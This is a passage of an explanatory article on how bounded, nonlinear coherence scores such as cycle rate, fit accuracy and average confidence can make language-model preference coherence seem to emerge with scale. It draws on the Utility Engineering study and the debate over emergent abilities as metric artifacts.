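# How bounded and nonlinear measures of preference coherence can make it seem to emerge with scale

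## How preference coherence is measured and what is said to emerge

Preference coherence is the degree to which a system's choices between pairs of options fit one consistent ranking of those options. Someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea has incoherent preferences, because no ranking agrees with all three choices. Psychologists and economists have long measured coherence in people and other animals. In the past few years, researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some report that coherence rises with scale, meaning that more capable models make contradictory choices less often and that more of their choices can be explained by assigning each option a single value.

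Researchers measure coherence indirectly, by giving a model thousands of small choices and condensing the answers into a score, such as the share of contradictions. Each score has a best possible value, and none changes in proportion to the model's underlying tendencies. As models improve smoothly, a score can therefore jump or level off near its best value. Readers need to know how the scores work to tell how much of a reported curve comes from the models and how much from the score. All the scores start from the same kind of question.

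### From single answers to choice probabilities

That question is a forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of two options, A or B. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only the letter. The options included receiving a kayak, spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike. Here, "prefers" means only that the model picks one option more often than the other; the method doesn't require that the model want it.

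The words "more often" are needed because a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely word. At temperature 1, which Mazeika and colleagues used for most of their experiments, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. They gave each model each prompt ten times.

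Some models also lean towards option A or option B regardless of what the options contain, so experimenters run every pair repeatedly in both orders and pool the results. An option's choice probability is the share of these trials in which the model picks it over the other option, and every measure of coherence starts from such probabilities. For example, if a model picks the kayak in nine of ten trials when the kayak is option A, but in only two of ten when it is option B, the kayak's choice probability is 11 out of 20, or 0.55.

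Pooling a model's answers from both orders of the options cancels out any bias toward one label, but it also hides that bias. The conference version of Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* gives an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when offered $10,000, and the car when offered $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is the model's way of expressing indifference, and they add that utility functions fit better after pooling. That conclusion may well be right for this example, but a model that always answers "A" and one that picks either option at random with equal probability would both have a pooled choice probability of 0.5, so this measure can't distinguish them.

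With twenty trials per pair, a model's share can also differ slightly from 0.5 by chance, even if the model has no preference. In that case, the share will be exactly 0.5 in less than a fifth of such sets of trials, and it will differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average.

### Why a consistent ranking amounts to a utility function

In the simplest case, a model always gives the same answer about a given pair of options. Decision theorists require two things of such answers, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two options, the model prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. When both hold, there is a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number.

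For a finite list of options without ties, a utility function can be constructed by assigning each option the number of options it beats. If x beats y, then by transitivity x also beats everything y beats, so x's number is higher by at least one. If preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no utility function exists, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. If ties are allowed, indifference must also be transitive. A model that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C, has no utility function even though its strict preferences are transitive.

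These numbers only rank the options. Any other numbers that keep the same order would work equally well, so a utility of 10 does not mean that an option is preferred twice as strongly as one with a utility of 5.

Completeness is hard to test with forced choice, because the model must answer whether or not it has a preference. Mazeika and colleagues therefore use a proxy, which they call average confidence. For each sampled pair, they take the choice probability of the favoured option, which lies between 50% and 100%, and they average this over all the pairs. Average confidence measures decisiveness, meaning how far choice probabilities lie from 50%. A model could be perfectly decisive on every pair and still have cyclic preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that confident preferences might be "merely random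 arrangements".

### The Thurstone model and the signal-to-noise ratio

Real answers do vary, and a fixed ranking has no room for a choice probability of 0.8. The usual remedy is a random utility model, in which the utility of each option fluctuates from one trial to the next. The version in *Utility Engineering* bears the name of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each option x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On each trial every option in the pair gets an independent draw, and the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two normal variables is itself normal, so the probability that x wins against y is

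P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at zero. To fit the model, a program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones.

Multiplying all the mean utilities and all the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. Choice probabilities therefore depend on how far apart the mean utilities are relative to the noise, not on their absolute size. The signal-to-noise ratio, r, is the standard deviation of mean utilities across options divided by the noise in each option's utility, σ, which is assumed to be the same for all options. Mazeika and colleagues let σ vary between options, so r simplifies their model, but it is the simplest quantity that could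 grow smoothly while the scores follow a different pattern.

Suppose there are only two options, a horse with mean utility +1 and a kayak with mean utility −1. Their average is 0 and each lies 1 away from it, so the spread is 1. If the noise σ is 2, the ratio r is 0.5. The means differ by 2 and the noise in the difference is √(4 + 4), or about 2.83, so the probability of choosing the horse is Φ(0.71), or 76%. Halving the noise to 1 raises r to 1 and the probability to 92%. Halving it again raises r to 2 and the probability to 99.8%. Starting from r = 0.25, where the probability is 64%, the first three doublings of r add 12, 16 and 8 percentage points. Further doublings add almost nothing because the probability is already close to its maximum of 100%.

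With many options, r determines how the choice probabilities are distributed. If the mean utilities follow a normal distribution and the pairs are drawn at random, the quantity inside Φ is also normal, with standard deviation r. At r = 1, the choice probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At higher values of r, they concentrate near 0 and 1. Choice data alone cannot show whether r rose because the mean utilities moved further apart or because the noise shrank, since both changes produce the same choice probabilities.

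### The design of *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, adopted these methods because they were concerned about risk. They argue that how dangerous an AI system is depends on its goals as well as its abilities, and it was unclear whether language models have goals in any meaningful sense. If a utility function fits a model's choices, they take that as evidence of a value system.

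The study uses 500 outcomes, each a short text. Its main text mentions 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, but its appendix lists 33 models, 28 open and 5 proprietary, as those used in most of the experiments. They range from Qwen2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion. All date from 2023 and 2024, so the curves end well before the models of 2026. All 33 are chat models, meaning that after the initial training on text, their developers trained them further to behave as assistants.

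Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask every language model about twenty times each. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report using 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. An algorithm starts with a sparse random selection of pairs, fits a Thurstone model to the answers, and then adds mainly pairs whose outcomes have similar fitted utilities and have appeared in few comparisons. The Thurstone model has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The researchers hold out a separate random sample of pairs for testing. Fit accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the option the language model prefers.

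In these results, "scale" means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. The charts plot this score on the horizontal axis. The score is only loosely related to the number of parameters. The researchers rank Llama 2 13B below Qwen2.5 1.5B by MMLU, although the Llama model has nearly nine times as many parameters. MMLU is also a percentage of right answers, so it cannot exceed 100%. A curve that looks straight against MMLU may look quite different against the amount of computation used in training.

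### What the study found

Mazeika and colleagues find that all three headline measures improve as MMLU scores rise. Average confidence increases, and fit accuracy increases "steadily". The probability that a random triad, a set of three options compared in all three pairs, forms a cycle "decreases sharply with model scale, dropping below 1% for the largest LLMs".

In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues added a useful baseline by running the whole procedure on an artificial chooser that answers "A" or "B" at random and comparing its results with GPT-4o's. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 would mean the models lie exactly on a straight line.

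| Measure | Best possible value | Random chooser | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 100% | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.873 |
| Cycle probability | 0% | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.787 (for its logarithm) |
| Fit accuracy | 100% | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.756 |

The random chooser's 58.7% is about what chance predicts. The measure's lowest possible value is 50%, but in twenty tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side comes up 58.8% of the time on average. The practical floor of the confidence scale is therefore nearer 59% than 50%.

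Mazeika and colleagues report cycle rates as logarithms, −0.484 for the random chooser and −1.61 for GPT-4o. The percentages in the table assume base 10, which is the base on the axis of their chart. In base 10, GPT-4o's rate is about 2.5%, or one triad in forty. GPT-4o is the most capable model by MMLU on their chart comparing utilities between models, so the statement that cycles fall below 1% for the largest models cannot hold for all of the models at the top. If the logarithms were natural, GPT-4o's rate would be about 20%, even further from that statement. A rate of 2.5% is still far from random, but it means a few contradictions rather than almost none, and the impression that coherence has emerged rests partly on the lower figure.

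Other changes between the preprint of February 2025 and the conference paper are modest. The conference paper drops "genuine" from the phrase "genuine internal utilities" in the conclusion. Elsewhere it goes further than the preprint, claiming that the results establish for the first time that language models have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense. A new limitations section says that utilities are hard to compare between models because each model may assume a different background state of the world, and that some moral rules fit badly into a utility function. None of the limitations concerns the shape of the measures. The published *Utility Engineering* keeps the words "sharply" and "steadily", and its abstract still says that coherence "emerges with scale".

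### Three things that "emergent" can mean

Writers on language models use "emergent" for at least three different properties, and evidence for one of them need not support another.

In one sense of the word, a property is emergent if nobody explicitly trained it into the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed". By that standard, nearly everything a neural network does is emergent, since engineers design only its simple structure and its training procedure. The values in *Utility Engineering* are emergent in this sense if no developer tried to instil them, and Mazeika and colleagues rely on this sense when they write of goals that arise outside what developers program.

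Their three measures do not test that claim, because a chart of coherence against MMLU shows how coherent each model is but not where the coherence came from. In a 2023 talk, the linguist Rogers objected to this use of "emergent" in general, arguing that nobody can show that a property arose without explicit training unless they analyse the training data. The objection is especially strong here because every model on the list had been through assistant training. That training commonly uses human judgements about which of two answers is better, and it could well make a model's choices more consistent. A comparison with the same models before assistant training would help to show how much of the coherence came from that training, but the list does not include those earlier versions.

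A second use of "emerge" means only that a property increases with scale. The evidence is strongest for this sense. Confidence, cycle probability and fit accuracy all move in the expected direction, with correlations between about 0.76 and 0.87 in absolute value. The chart for fit accuracy is titled "Coherent Preferences Emerge With Scale" and shows scattered points that trend upward.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes how researchers also came to use "emergence" for capabilities that arise suddenly and unexpectedly as models grow. Much of this discussion draws on a slightly weaker definition from Wei and colleagues. According to Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Read strictly, this definition allows the ability to appear gradually.

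Preference coherence as *Utility Engineering* measures it does not obviously meet even this weaker condition. The axis for fit accuracy starts at about 65%, well above the random chooser's 50.3%, so even the weakest models on the chart rank options with some consistency. The closest match is a different experiment, in which Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple statistical models that estimate an option's utility from the network's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest model and much better on the larger ones. That chart covers only three models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is too few to show whether the change was abrupt.

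Of the three headline findings, only the "sharp" fall in cycles sounds sudden, and the reported numbers are compatible with a gradual decline. The correlation of −0.787 is for the logarithm of the cycle probability. A straight line in logarithms means that the probability shrinks by the same factor at each step. If it halves each time, from 32% to 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%, the drops are 16, 8, 4 and 2 points, so on an ordinary axis this steady decline looks like a plunge followed by a plateau. Mazeika and colleagues identify no threshold at which coherence sets in, and they use the word "steadily" for the trend in fit accuracy.

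Their case therefore rests mainly on the claims that nobody trained these values in and that coherence grows with scale. Rogers cites the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that emergence can be an artifact of the metric, which applies most directly to how suddenly coherence seems to appear. Under the Thurstone model, a higher r raises confidence and fit accuracy and lowers the rate of cycles, so a real increase in r should appear on all three measures. But each measure changes fastest over its own range of r, so a model passing through that range will seem to change abruptly on that measure even if r rises at a constant pace.

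## How the choice of metric can create or remove a jump

The idea that a metric alone can produce a jump comes from research on abilities such as arithmetic. In 2022, the BIG-Bench team, which had built a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, noticed that some sudden improvements disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this observation into a mathematical model and tested its predictions in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They dispute the claim that abilities appear suddenly and at unpredictable model sizes, but not that larger models do better.

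### From one token to a whole answer

A language model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or digits. Suppose the right answer to a sum is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. Exact match scores the answer 1 if all five tokens are right and 0 otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent, the average score is p⁵, or p^L for an answer of L tokens. Token edit distance counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the model's only errors are substitutions, the average distance is L(1 − p).

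| Per-token accuracy p | Exact match on five tokens | Average edit distance | Model size (smallest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 | about 4,800 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.3 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 4.7. Both changes reduce the edit distance by 0.05.

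The last column depends on how p changes with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues take this relationship from scaling laws, the finding that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, roughly as a power of its size. The error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. If a model with N parameters has cross-entropy (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α). The table assumes α = −0.5 for illustration.

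In this model, exact match rises later than per-token accuracy, but no more steeply, when both are plotted against the logarithm of model size. Raising p to the fifth power multiplies the cross-entropy by five, which with α = −0.5 has the same effect as making the model 25 times smaller. Exact match on five tokens therefore follows the same S-shaped curve as accuracy on one token, shifted to the right by a factor of 25 in size. A researcher who tests models on the flat lower part of that curve, and then one much larger model, will see almost no improvement followed by a jump, even though per-token accuracy was rising throughout.

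A small test set makes the flat part look even flatter. At p = 0.5 the true exact-match score is 3%, but a model with that score has a 53% chance of getting every question wrong on a 20-question test. On 1,000 questions, it would get about 31 right. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore name too little test data as another cause of apparent emergence, along with too few large models.

The formula p^L assumes that token errors are independent, which the paper acknowledges is false. If a model with p = 0.8 always gets either all five tokens right or all five wrong, its exact-match score is 80% rather than the 33% the formula gives. If it makes exactly one error in every answer, the score is 0. In all these cases, answers average one wrong token. An all-or-nothing score therefore depends on how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

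Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps without requiring several correct tokens in a row. BIG-Bench's multiple choice grade is 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. The grade on a single question can therefore change abruptly, but the average over many questions jumps only if many of their grades change at about the same model size.

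### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

Schaeffer and colleagues' main experiment used four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. The researchers scored the same outputs by exact match and by edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, exact match stayed near zero and then rose sharply at the largest model, while edit distance improved gradually. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next one down, so the data can't show what happens in between.

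When tested on more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. As answers got longer, exact match fell approximately geometrically, as p^L predicts, and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to length. These results are harder to dismiss than the smoother curve alone, because they were predicted from the score's formula.

For BIG-Bench, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published results. Its emergence score, calculated for each combination of task, metric and model family, is the range of the results divided by the typical step from one model to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Multiple choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand by Wei, who led the best-known paper on them. This suggests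 that the choice of metric matters, but the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks that use those two metrics, since common metrics would account for many of the jumps even if metrics had no effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available. They took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also warn that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some curves will jump by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although the minimum figures they give multiply to only 88,000.

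Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained one set of networks to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, for some cutoffs the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. They got similar results by requiring networks to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create apparent emergence, but not how many of the published cases arose that way, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have genuinely emergent abilities.

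### Whether the jumps really disappear

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (first published in 2025 and since updated to cover work from 2026), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci dispute that the jumps "evaporate". One of their objections is that edit distance can be small when the numerical error is large. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of edit distance as a measure of arithmetic, and it shows that a smoother metric isn't automatically better. It doesn't affect the finding that the same outputs give differently shaped curves under different scores.

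Berti and colleagues also object to the axes. When Schaeffer and colleagues showed that small models score above zero, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Berti and colleagues ask why that rise shouldn't count as a jump. It should count as one for anyone who needs fully correct sums. The large rise in exact match is real, but p^L predicts it, so we can't infer from it that something equally sudden happened inside the model.

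Berti and colleagues also find the threshold in the BIG-Bench analysis too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues required an emergence score above 100, so a 90-point rise would count only if the typical step was below 0.9 points. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also count. Their example of a jump, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has an emergence score of 8.5, so it would fail even the looser test. With so few models, the score mainly detects curves that are almost flat before they rise.

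There is stronger evidence that some jumps don't come from the metric, because a handful of tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, jumped even under metrics with partial credit. But a metric with partial credit can still be nonlinear. The translation result uses BLEU, which compares a translation with a reference by counting matching sequences of one to four words. If a model gets each word right independently with probability p, a sequence of four words matches with probability p⁴, and the geometric mean BLEU takes over the four lengths is roughly p^2.5. Schaeffer and colleagues list BLEU among the sharp metrics. The translation jump is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems.

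### A tipping point under continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of each model throughout training, tested them on twelve tasks, and plotted the results against pre-training loss (the average cross-entropy on the training text) instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

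On eight tasks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Du and colleagues rescored the two exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the tipping point remained under both metrics.

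The Brier score was already improving before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the exam. For questions with four options, they add up the squared errors on all four. A model that always puts its full probability on option A scores 1.5 on average if the correct answers are evenly distributed, while a model that always gives each option 25% gets a much better score of 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge.

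They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA experiment. They calculate the scores that guessing would earn on its four tasks and conclude that only the largest LaMDA model beat chance, so the smooth curve showed small models becoming less confident in their wrong answers. This reply is plausible but not certain, because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the Brier score. Berti and colleagues add that one of the four tasks showed no jump even under the original metric.

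Du and colleagues thus refute the claim that switching to a continuous metric always removes a late onset. But they don't establish a sudden leap, since performance "gradually climbs" after the tipping point. They tested continuous metrics on only two of the four late-starting tasks, and the value 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens.

Schaeffer later found that the Brier score did not solve the problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how multiple-choice scores are calculated from a model's raw probabilities, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between the score and the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, about 90% of questions had a correlation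 above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when they divided that probability by the total for all the available options. Switching to the Brier score left the share almost unchanged, and using accuracy lowered it further.

Whether a model answers correctly also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.30 as models grow, while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The model has become better at predicting the correct text, but its answer has changed from right to wrong. Forced choice depends on how the options compare, and a smooth trend in one option's probability doesn't guarantee a smooth trend in that comparison. A smooth fall in a model's prediction error therefore can't by itself show that its choice probabilities change smoothly.

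### Jumps that depend on the training run

Most scaling curves show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models of each size many times with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its data. In one experiment, they used hundreds of seeds to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that had mostly learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy changed much more gradually.

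A curve based on one run per size can jump because, by chance, a smaller network failed and the next larger one succeeded. Other seeds give a nearly straight line with the same data and settings.

To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the groups remained. This score is continuous, but it depends only on the worst token, so it keeps some of the character of an all-or-nothing metric. Their experiment on larger models doesn't have this weakness. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 resets produced two groups even under ordinary loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single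 group (p < 0.001). With the same mixture, the larger Qwen2.5 1.5B reliably did at least as well as guessing.

One group of the small models scored near 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because these models didn't produce valid answers in the multiple-choice format. Much of the split therefore reflected whether a model had learned to answer with a letter. Forced choice in coherence studies also requires a one-letter answer, so a model that hasn't learned the format may appear to have no consistent preferences.

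These findings count against both older positions. If the groups persist under a continuous loss, the metric can't be the only source of jumps. If the chance of success rises gradually with size, a jump in one curve doesn't mark the size at which an ability becomes possible. In the addition experiment, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. But resetting two layers of a finished model is a low-compute substitute for training it again from scratch, and nobody has trained a model of commercial size with hundreds of different seeds.

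### The debate in 2026

Both sides accept the arithmetic of p^L and that a threshold can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. They disagree about how much of the published evidence these effects explain. The survey by Berti and colleagues describes evidence on both sides. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text and did find sharp transitions in how much the models memorised, even when they measured loss.

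A smooth loss curve can also hide an abrupt change. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. They report an abrupt shift from fragments to real words that was visible in vocabulary statistics but not in the loss. The result comes from one very small model, but it illustrates why a smooth average doesn't prove that every component changed smoothly.

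According to Berti and colleagues, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a claim of emergence needs evidence of a new, simpler mechanism inside the network. On this view, performance curves can't settle whether a capability is emergent. Zhilin Zhao (2026) sets a more modest requirement in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Anyone claiming emergence should specify the sequence of models, the distribution of tasks and the scoring function, because changing any of them can change the curve. Zhao separates jumps that come from a metric's threshold from those that come from the formation of a new mechanism, and places between them transitions that are smooth in every finite model but grow sharper with size.

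### What the argument needs before it applies to coherence

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument starts from fixed model outputs. For coherence, this means computing every score from the same recorded choices, with the same prompts, pairs and temperature. Temperature matters because at temperature 0 a model gives one answer for each order of the options, so a choice probability averaged over both orders can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The data therefore already contain a threshold before anyone computes a score. Comparing a cycle rate at temperature 0 with a continuous score at temperature 1 would change both the metric and the data.

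Their argument also concerns one model family at a time. The 33 models in *Utility Engineering* come from several developers, who trained them in different ways. If two models next to each other on the chart differ sharply in coherence, the cause may be the metric, the training recipe or, given what Zhao and colleagues found, chance variation between training runs.

The choice of metric can explain a jump only if the underlying quantity changes smoothly, and whether it does for coherence is an open question. Scaling laws describe a model's average error in predicting text, so they give no direct reason to expect r, the signal-to-noise ratio of a model's utilities, to follow a power law or any other smooth curve. To find out, researchers would have to estimate r for each model and plot it. If r itself jumps, changing the metric shouldn't remove the jump. A smooth curve against MMLU scores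 would be weaker evidence than it looks, since MMLU is one of the exams on which Du and colleagues found a tipping point.

The last requirement is a known link from that quantity to the score. For exact match, the link is p^L, which holds only approximately because errors aren't independent. Independence is even less plausible for sets of options, because comparisons that share an option all depend on how the model evaluates it. The Thurstone model offers an alternative, because the choice probabilities it predicts determine the expected value of each coherence score. The accuracy of that link depends on how well the Thurstone model fits the choices.

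Coherence also differs from accuracy in that a single preference is neither right nor wrong. If a model picks the kayak over the car, only further choices can reveal a contradiction. In arithmetic, the correct answer is the same for every model, so p has an obvious meaning for a single token. A coherence score has no such per-item accuracy behind it, so a researcher has to choose the underlying quantity and defend the choice.

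Decisiveness comes straight from the choice probabilities, but a decisive model can still have cyclic preferences. For example, it might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.95. Another model might pick A over B and B over C with probability 0.6, and A over C with probability 0.69. It is far less decisive, yet a Thurstone model with equally spaced utilities fits its choices almost perfectly. Decisiveness could therefore rise smoothly whether preferences are cyclic or fit a utility model.

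The ratio r separates the two cases better because it refers to utilities on a single scale, but no value of r can produce the first model's cycle. Fitting a Thurstone model to those choices would give nearly equal utilities and an r near zero, as if the first model were choosing at random. Anyone who uses r as the underlying quantity therefore needs to report how well the Thurstone model fits at every model size. Otherwise, a change from strong but contradictory preferences to consistent ones would look the same as a fall in noise.

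## What cycle counts and transitivity rates respond to

The ratio r describes the model's choices, but studies report scores such as the cycle rate or the transitivity rate. The cycle rate is the share of triads that form a loop in either direction, and the transitivity rate is one minus the cycle rate. A single triad is the simplest case for seeing how the two scores change with the model.

### From three choice probabilities to one cycle

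Let a be the probability that a model picks A over B, b the probability that it picks B over C, and c the probability that it picks C over A. If the model answers the three questions separately, the chance of a loop in one direction is abc, and the chance of a loop in the other is (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). Therefore

cycle probability = abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

When a model chooses at random among three options, its three pairwise choices have eight equally likely results, two of which are loops. The probability of a loop is therefore 1/4, and the expected transitivity rate is 75%. A model that scores 80% is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect transitivity.

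The cycle probability is also slow to move away from 1/4. Write each choice probability as one half plus a lean, so that a = 1/2 + α, b = 1/2 + β and c = 1/2 + γ. The formula then becomes

cycle probability = 1/4 + αβ + βγ + γα

Every term after the 1/4 is a product of two leans. If the model has a preference about only one of the three pairs, all the products are zero and the cycle probability is exactly 1/4, even if the model is certain about that pair. Weak preferences barely affect the score, because shrinking all three leans to a tenth of their size shrinks the departure from 1/4 to a hundredth of its size.

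The decisive but cyclic model from the previous section, with probability 0.95 at each step of its loop, has a cycle probability of 86%. The less decisive but consistent model, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, has a cycle probability of 22%, close to the 25% expected from random choices. So a model with a cycle rate near 25% may still have a ranking that its choices follow only loosely.

### The same error rate on every pair

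Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but on every pair it picks the lower-ranked option with probability e. It can produce a cycle in two ways. It can get only the A–C pair wrong, with probability e(1 − e)², or it can get both A–B and B–C wrong and A–C right, with probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e).

| Error rate e | Cycle rate | Transitivity rate | Progress from chance to perfection |
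|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 76% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 84% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 99.01% | 96% |

Cutting the error rate from 50% to 40% lowers the cycle rate by one percentage point, while cutting it from 20% to 10% lowers the cycle rate by seven. If errors fell at a constant pace as models grew, the cycle rate would barely improve among weak models and improve quickly among stronger ones. A reader could easily mistake this pattern for coherence that emerges late.

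The distortion is fairly mild, though. The cycle rate follows a parabola as the error rate changes, with no sudden drop. Half of its total fall happens as the error rate drops from 50% to about 15%, and the other half over the last 15 points. When errors are rare, the cycle rate is almost equal to the error rate, so halving the errors roughly halves the cycles.

### Why errors on close pairs make few cycles

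A single error rate for all pairs is unrealistic, because a model is more likely to choose inconsistently between a kayak and a horse than between a kayak and an asteroid strike. Suppose it picks between the kayak and the horse at random, but prefers each of them to the asteroid strike with probability 0.99. The cycle probability is 2 × 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 1%. If all three pairs instead had the average of these error rates, the cycle probability would be 14%.

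Swapping two neighbours in a ranking leaves it consistent. To produce a cycle among three options, a model has to misorder either the widest pair, meaning the two options furthest apart in utility, or both of the narrower pairs. In a Thurstone model, errors are least likely on the widest pair.

The Thurstone model gives a formula for the average over many triads. The formula was derived for this reference and is not a published result about language models. It assumes that mean utilities are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that each comparison adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ to both options. The ratio r is defined as s/σ.

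Let D(AB) be A's utility minus B's in their comparison, and define D(BC) and D(CA) in the same way. A cycle occurs when all three differences are positive or all three are negative. Each has variance 2s² + 2σ². Any two of them share one option, whose mean utility counts positively in one difference and negatively in the other, so their covariance is −s². The noise adds nothing to the covariance because it is fresh each time. The correlation between any two differences is therefore

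ρ = −s² / (2s² + 2σ²) = −r² / (2(1 + r²))

For three normal variables with mean zero and the same correlation ρ between each pair, the probability that all are positive is 1/8 + (3/(4π)) arcsin ρ. Doubling this to include the case where all are negative gives

cycle rate = 1/4 − (3/(2π)) arcsin( r² / (2(1 + r²)) )

At r = 0 this equals 1/4. As r grows without limit, the arcsine approaches π/6 and the cycle rate approaches zero.

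| r | Choices that go against the mean utilities | Cycle rate | Cycle rate if the same errors fell evenly on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 23.6% | 24.4% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 20.2% | 22.8% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
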